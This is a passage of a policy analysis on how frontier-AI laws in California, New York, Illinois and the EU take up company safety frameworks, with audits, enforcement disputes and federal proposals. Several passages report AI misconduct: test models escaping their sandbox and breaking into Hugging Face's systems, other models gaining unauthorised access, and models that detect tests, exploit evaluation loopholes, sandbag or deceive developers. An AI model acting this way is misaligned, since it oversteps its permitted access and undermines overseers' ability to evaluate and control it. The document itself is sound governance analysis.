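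| Who may see it | The public, if the company published it | The public, with redactions; state officials see summaries on internal use | The AI Office; the public sees summaries only where necessary |
| Bad result or breach | The company decides what to do; no legal penalty | No general ban on release; fines of up to $1 million in California, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

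### Third-party audits, dropped twice and then kept

Most of the bills included some kind of outside check at some point. CSIS traces this provision through the bills and discusses evaluators, who test the model itself, together with auditors, who examine whether the company did what it was supposed to do.

SB 53 originally did not require outside evaluation. Legislators added the requirement in July 2025, a month after the California experts recommended it, and removed it before the final vote. An early version of New York's RAISE contained a similar duty, but it met fierce opposition and was left out of the law that Hochul signed. Both states now require companies only to disclose how far they involved third parties. A Massachusetts bill would do the same, while a Michigan bill would require outside evaluation.

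Illinois kept its audit requirement, so from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and although the developer can pay the auditor, it can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must provide the material that the auditor reasonably needs, though it may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may limit note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures and recommends improvements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

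METR points out that the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. A company that sets a dangerously high threshold and sticks to it could still pass the audit.

The EU Code comes closer to having the models tested. Under it, signatories should bring in independent evaluators for a new model unless it resembles one already considered safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

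It isn't clear why the audit survived in Illinois. Legislators had two existing laws to build on, so they could concentrate on one addition, and the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare. Concern about frontier models had also risen since California acted, particularly after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. CSIS links that episode to a change of mood in the federal government, but not to the Illinois vote.

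### Did lawmakers copy the companies?

In one of SB 53's formal findings, the California Legislature said that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The Legislature adopted the companies' method, and the gaps in their reporting were a reason to make it compulsory, much as low use of HACCP in meat plants was a reason to require it in the 1990s.

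The list in California's SB 53 includes several of the components that METR found in early frameworks, such as thresholds, safeguards and weight security, but not conditions for halting a release. A company must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it need not name any circumstances in which it would hold the model back. Every Seoul signatory had promised to hold a model back in the extreme case. A company that puts such a promise in its framework must keep it, so the law could punish a cautious company for a release that it would permit from a company that had promised less.

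Legislators could also have combined the best parts of different frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. SB 53 requires companies to address many of the same subjects but doesn't require them to match the best existing practice on any of them.

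Other parts of the laws came from elsewhere. CSIS traces the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and because the number is arbitrary, its reuse is a sign of borrowing. The Seoul commitments did not include duties to report incidents. Anthropic published a proposed transparency law in 2025 to influence these debates, but according to CSIS the proposal omitted security measures, which SB 53 includes.

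CSIS argues that governments and companies developed all these texts together between autumn 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved, rather than copying in one direction. Bengio supported SB 1047 before joining the work on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California expert report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. State legislators coordinated with one another, and some campaign groups worked on both the American bills and the Code. Only a few companies could build frontier models, so regulators everywhere heard from mostly the same firms.

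These connections show how ideas could have spread, but they don't establish which ideas spread this way. They also explain the similarities better than the differences. Bengio supported outside checks in both the EU and California, but only the EU's Code kept them. The strength of the opposition in each place probably mattered more to this difference than who had advised on the text.

CSIS also cites a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which compared company frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. That could mean the frameworks shaped the Code or the Code shaped the frameworks. More than half of the frameworks known by November 2025 had appeared that year, when the Code was in draft or already published. Some companies may have written theirs to fit the Code, just as the bill that became the GDPR influenced the smart-meter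 template. Comparing the Code only with frameworks published before its drafting began would better test whether the companies came first.

The two explanations are compatible. SB 53's own findings are strong evidence that its framework requirement came from company practice, but METR, Karnofsky and the British government had helped shape that practice from the start. CSIS's account explains the development of that practice better than it explains the final wording of the laws.

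The three state laws don't count as three separate cases of copying from companies, because New York plainly worked from California's text. Both texts describe their own state as "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research" and list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's possible benefits. Illinois's law was also "modeled after" the other two, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

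Any government worried about these risks might have written similar rules without the influence of companies or shared advisers. China offers a rough comparison. Since August 2023 it has required many providers of public generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers topics such as political values, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "red lines" for dangerous capabilities in 2025. They recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory, which its regulators had not done. The comparison is inconclusive because China's early rules mostly addressed different harms, but it shows that a government can regulate AI before release without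 asking each company to write its own framework.

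## Do the new AI laws hold companies to their frameworks?

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. But the developer decides which of its documents is the legal framework and how precisely to word it, and the state has no routine way to check whether the developer followed it. These limits began to matter within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026.

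### Earlier promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

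*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the commitments' own wording. For model weights, they looked for cybersecurity measures, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company passed a test only if its own public documents, gathered up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence; leaks and press reports did not count.

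The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero in that category.

The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their model weights. The signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and safety, but not on how they kept their other commitments, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders could check than of what the companies did. They also can't show whether the companies would have done the same without the promises.

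Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more specific, fit each company's business, and require companies to publish evidence, for instance in a report after six months. SB 53, the California law, partly does this by requiring companies to publish frameworks and model reports. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify what companies report, so the attorney general would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the office's own suspicions.

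### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it said would reflect what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. It also praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew.

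Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and removed its best-known commitment. Earlier versions promised that the company would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers generally took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

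For the most dangerous models, the policy's recommendations for developers differ greatly from Anthropic's own plan. If a model could help an expert team create a new biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, the policy recommends that developers protect it even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

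Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it has.

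Suppose, though, that Anthropic and two competitors reach this level at about the same time, and one of the two has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise applies. One careless competitor is thus enough to release Anthropic from its promise to delay, though it must explain its reasoning for going ahead in a public Risk Report. If that reasoning depends heavily on the risks that other companies are already creating, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also approve the report.

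#### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Capability thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer show whether a model was safe. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

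Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards in its old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

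The old policy had also given the company a reason to underrate its models. If an ambiguous test result would trigger a damaging slowdown, staff are under pressure to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments as prototypes for regulation and led the work on version 3.0, described this pressure as enormous, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The same pressure is a serious problem for any law built on company thresholds, because a heavier penalty for crossing a threshold without safeguards also gives companies a stronger motive not to find that a model has crossed it.

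The old policy did lead Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, and the company activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says this was feasible at reasonable cost. So, at least in this case, the company kept its commitment while it was affordable and changed it before it became very expensive.

#### A mixed verdict from outside

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that they disliked the change at first but became more positive. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic may strengthen, rather than strong ones it could relax. Williams and Freund would rather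 have an honest account of a company's limits than a promise it won't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally.

They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that the company considered the danger serious. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends a release will attract less attention. The reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic judges that a report covers a highly capable model and omits a significant amount of information.

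Their other concern was that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Only two years earlier, companies had promised at Seoul to hold back models they could not make safe enough. The Institute's finding does not prove that the others followed Anthropic, since they faced the same competition.

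#### Is the binding document the weaker one?

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, objects to the division into two documents. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says that the compliance framework is "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and that it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, the state could enforce little, because the detailed promises would be in the voluntary policy.

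Anthropic says its compliance framework explains its "approach to mitigations", which is consistent with Gallagher's criticism but doesn't prove it. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons because SB 53 does, whereas version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no thresholds for any of these. The law therefore seems to have widened the list of risks that Anthropic addresses in writing, even if it did not make the company commit to stronger safeguards.

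Coglianese and Lazer's firms plan less when the law makes their plans binding, and an AI company similarly has a reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of a legal document. This partly justifies Anthropic's use of separate legal and voluntary documents. If the law had forced it to publish only one, it might have chosen the cautious one, and the public would have lost the more informative voluntary policy. Having two documents is more troubling if people assume that the law protects promises made only in the voluntary policy. If Gallagher is right, the pause commitment was never in the document that SB 53 enforces. Anthropic openly explained why it abandoned the commitment, but it did so by choice, and the law did nothing to keep the commitment in place.

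The voluntary policy has also kept changing. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth revision in less than five months. This version keeps the split between company plans and industry recommendations but redefines some thresholds. The threshold for automated research, for example, now applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and AI is probably the cause. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a company has promised at any given time.

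OpenAI's critics have treated its original Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 enforces. That led to the first public dispute over whether a developer had broken the law.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning that it might enable significant harm, especially if automated or used on a large scale. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model with this rating, and that the company had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer, for instance by deceiving it, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

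OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model combined a high cybersecurity rating with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed out that it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, thought the text was clear, as did two other commentators Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

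Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, the public has to rely on the company's own account of the facts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on a measure of autonomous work.

OpenAI could also have easily avoided the dispute by rewriting the unclear sentence before the release, since SB 53 lets a company amend its framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A company that breached its framework would therefore have failed to meet a very low standard, but it could easily prevent another breach by amending the framework, without making any model safer.

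The attorney general's office told Fortune, which published Nolan's article, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state accepts a company's own reading of an unclear sentence, companies will have a reason to write vaguely. A strict reading by a court, like the Canadian courts' reading of the word "shall", would instead give them a reason to write clearly or promise less.

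Gallagher describes two similar disputes. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson said the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied, but added that Google had done more safety evaluations. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that people had already been using the new model while Google cited tests of the old one. This inference is plausible but not certain.

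The other dispute dates from before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, and it argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%.

xAI's framework contained a number that anyone could check, so the inconsistency was obvious. OpenAI's dispute turned on the meaning of a sentence and Google's on which model was running, and in both an outsider has much more trouble proving a breach. A law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to leave such numbers out.

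SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a large AI company. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more, but companies faced those pressures before the law existed. SB 53 probably adds most by giving critics an official standard to cite and someone in government to complain to.

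Gallagher does not think audits alone would fix this, because the companies would still write the standards. She suggests looking at American accounting, where a private expert body, rather than the companies themselves, writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Electricity has a similar arrangement, in which NERC drafts standards and FERC approves them. For the other side, Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to choose good ones. Both could be right, since legislators may be poorly placed to write technical rules, and so may the companies bound by them.

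### An incident that companies did not have to report

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion, and OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then revealed other cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

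SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. As KQED explains, the reporting requirement covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An official from the state's emergency services office confirmed at an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

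Some of the narrowness came from late bargaining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that September 2025 amendments limited some reportable incidents to those that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Even the earlier wording might not have covered a test. Senator Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's annual audits might have revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI contained its models.

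Outsiders had no legal right of access, so they learned only what OpenAI allowed. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public still learned far more from their report than through SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

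Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in, separate from the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Investigators can examine whether OpenAI followed its framework even if the company had no duty to report the incident, so the gap in the reporting rule does not necessarily exempt the whole episode from the law.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. It had lobbied against SB 53 and supported it only after Governor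 Newsom signed it.

The request was convenient for OpenAI because it came after the company had suffered the bad publicity, and the rule would bind competitors that had disclosed nothing. One journalist noted that the request also let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models were. But Calvin, usually a critic, welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

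California's legislative session had only days left, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. On 7 December, California senators introduced a broader package of bills that proposed safety standards, human oversight, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, had also included a shutdown requirement.

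Ziosi et al. offer a more generous standard for judging SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws while leaving companies to design their own safeguards in the meantime. By that standard, the law can succeed even if it never forces a company to change a model. But the July incident was the kind of evidence legislators needed, and it reached them because two companies chose to publish it.

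### Rules that companies do not write

The federal government has begun to intervene directly in releases. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

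This scheme has more force than SB 53, because officials can stop a release even if the company's framework permits it. A company that cooperates because it fears export controls isn't really volunteering. The scheme is much less open, though, and the public can't tell what standard the government applies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the scheme worked, according to The Information.

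The White House has also turned to outside checks, which California and New York had dropped from their bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers a deadline of 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Congress has several proposals that go beyond company-written rules. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Obernolte's office presented it as part of a larger national framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care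 and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

By early December, three major proposals were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

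- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

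None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, as the September draft would. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, who published an outline with two Democrats on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Congress has passed none of these proposals, so they are better evidence of what legislators now think possible than of what companies will have to do.

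Companies are trying to influence these bills too. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. That would give officials a say in whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which SB 53 does not. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could forestall stronger rules. He argued that it might even make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Hashim is a journalist arguing for stricter law, and the draft may have been an opening position. But a weak federal law could hold back regulation more than a voluntary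 framework does, because legislators who have just passed a law on a subject are often slow to return to it.

By mid-October, soon after the EU's powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models took effect, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market as well as seek fines. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the EU has a gap very like California's, and the Commission could not use its stronger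 powers when a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

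## How far do the earlier cases apply to frontier AI?

Officials in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels are deciding how much of AI companies' own safety frameworks to keep in law, and the earlier cases offer them some guidance. Five conditions might explain why voluntary practice led to firmer rules in some fields than in others. The entries on speed are rough judgements.

| Condition | Environmental assessment (Canada) | Privacy assessment (EU) | Supply-chain checks (Germany) | Frontier AI |
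|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the method | The federal Cabinet | Regulators wrote handbooks; industry drafted the RFID and smart-meter methods | The UN and OECD, then the German government | Mostly the companies, with help from METR and the UK government |
| Announced target | None | None, though regulators later reported very low take-up | At least half of large companies by 2020 | None; the Seoul signatories had only a deadline for publishing frameworks |
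| Who could reject weak work | Courts, from 1989, mainly where a department had skipped an assessment | Regulators could reject an industry's method and, since 2018, can act on a single assessment | Nobody before 2023, then a federal agency | Nobody at first; now the EU's AI Office, while US states can mainly punish broken promises |
| Number covered | Thousands of projects a year | Any organisation with a high-risk use of data | About 7,400 companies in the surveys, fewer under the law | About five leading developers |
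| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Slow | Very fast |
| What followed | A statute in 1995, cut back in 2012 | A firmer duty with fines, but optional publication | A law in 2021, narrower than the voluntary plan and now facing cuts | Compulsory frameworks; companies choose most of the content in the US, less of it in the EU |

### Testing the comparison

The American AI laws leave a great deal to the companies they regulate. This may be because the companies wrote the method while nobody could reject it, but AI also has the fewest firms and the fastest change of the four cases in the table, and either of those could be the cause. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, because the five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways.

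A bigger problem is that the table includes only fields where a law followed. Suppose 20 of 100 industries that assess themselves voluntarily later face a law, compared with 40 of 100 industries that do nothing. Voluntary practice would then halve the chance of a law. Someone who studied only the 20 would see voluntary practice come before the law every time, and might well conclude that it led to the law.

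The four cases are not fully independent either, since privacy officials borrowed from environmental assessment. Outside events also affected several of them. Canada's government waited for a majority before cutting its 1992 Act, and Germany's target mattered because the governing parties had promised in their coalition agreement to act on the result. If the 2011 Canadian election had gone differently, the Act might have survived and codification would look more durable.

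Rost (2026) met the same difficulty in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. Some kinds of oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but the arrangements for the most capable systems might have been badly designed for unrelated reasons, so Rost concluded that six cases can suggest patterns but not show what caused them.

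Inferences from changes within a single case are safer, because most other things stayed the same. The RFID industry added a proper account of risk after regulators rejected its first draft. Canadian departments treated the Guidelines Order as advice until courts enforced it, although its wording had not changed. So the power to reject weak work can improve it. Germany's surveys similarly support the claim that a documented failure can help pass a law, though not that it usually does.

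Another pattern also holds, though less certainly. In meat, electricity, German supply chains and Californian AI, the voluntary method passed into law fairly easily, while political bargaining or a regulator decided the penalties and exact scope. The politics differed across these fields, so the pattern is probably not a coincidence. But we can't tell from these cases how often voluntary practice prevents a law altogether.

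Frontier AI has a set of failed bills to examine, which the earlier cases mostly lack. CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits entrenchment, but legislators may simply pass less demanding bills more readily, whether or not they resemble industry practice. Illinois also enacted an audit duty that California and New York had dropped, so companies' existing practice did not strictly limit what the law could require.

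### Where AI differs

#### A handful of developers

CSIS thought California's thresholds would in practice cover only two developers, xAI and OpenAI, based on public estimates of computing power in May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since Anthropic has written a framework to comply with the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

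There are so few frontier AI companies that a government could examine each one closely. The institute suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Germany's supply-chain agency had 38 people working on its controls, and the same number would provide seven for each AI developer. Weak practices are therefore less likely to become entrenched when there are few companies, provided that the government hires the examiners.

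Having so few companies also makes it easier to forestall regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry joined, and it is much easier to sign up five companies than 7,400.

The rules may also come to suit existing companies. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems. Kimura argued that the monitoring OpenAI wanted California to require would raise costs for smaller developers and give OpenAI a protective "moat". OpenAI had made much the same argument a year earlier, when it opposed state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." California's $500 million revenue threshold currently spares most start-ups, so the danger arises mainly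 if legislators lower that threshold. Kimura also accepted that the extra protection monitoring provides might be necessary.

#### Regulators who know less than the firms

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers and that regulators have limited expertise and information. But they argue that judging a company's practices is much easier than specifying them. European privacy regulators made such a judgment on RFID when they noticed that a method they had not written lacked a risk assessment.

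Hiring experts can narrow the gap between a regulator and a company, but Rost worries more about the gap between the overseers and the AI itself. COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does little or no better than untrained volunteers. Only trade secrecy conceals how it works, so forced disclosure would solve most of the problem of understanding it. Disclosure may not be enough for recent frontier models, which can detect a test and change their behaviour. An inspector with full access to the weights and training records may still not know what the model would do outside the test. This makes entrenchment more likely, because a regulator who can't show that a company's test is inadequate has little basis for rejecting it.

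#### Unsettled ways to measure danger

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers may therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

Specific tests are unlikely to become law under these conditions, because companies abandon tests that no longer work. Procedures are more likely to, because legal endogeneity, in which the law adopts the practices of the organizations it regulates, is more likely when nobody can measure the outcome.

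Some numbers have also persisted, such as the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, uses the same threshold, although it calls computing power an imperfect proxy because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Fixed rules become outdated quickly when technology changes fast. OpenAI first rated a model "high" for cybersecurity risk in February 2026. By August, it had announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. By comparison, the RFID industry and its regulators took 21 months to agree on a method. But a company's own threshold can still affect what it does. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

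#### Competition between countries

CSIS describes a US administration intent on winning an AI race, particularly against China, and hostile to rules that might slow American companies. Competitiveness is an old argument against regulation. The RFID industry used it in the preface to its first draft, and the EU cited competitiveness when it shrank the supply-chain directive. The argument is probably more persuasive for AI, because governments also see AI as a matter of national security.

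Competition makes company frameworks more likely to become entrenched in statutes, because opponents can argue that any stricter rule would help a rival. Security fears can also lead the government to intervene abruptly, as when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Such orders reduce the influence of company frameworks over a particular release, but they do not strengthen the weak statutes.

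### Who should write the substance of the rules?

Nobody prominent in this dispute wants legislators to write testing protocols. The disagreement is over who decides whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defends laws that leave technical standards open. On a Lawfare podcast in 2024, Ball supported transparency about safety plans, partly because it would help clarify what the law meant by "reasonable care". This argument is strong because once every developer's plan is public, a court can compare a careless company with careful ones, and the standard can rise without new legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. By June 2026, Ball wanted government-certified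 auditors to check each developer against its own framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*.

But published plans raise the standard only if they improve. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, so a court comparing their plans might have found less caution than two years earlier. A court can find a whole industry careless, as one did with the tugboats, but only after someone has suffered harm. Another of Ball's ideas would reduce the number of such rulings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that developers could opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight and in return gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

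Anthropic has asked for flexible transparency standards, and its co-founder Jack Clark praised SB 53 for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic's experience supports the request. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it once relied on, and a law that required those tests in 2023 would have kept companies running them long after they stopped being informative.

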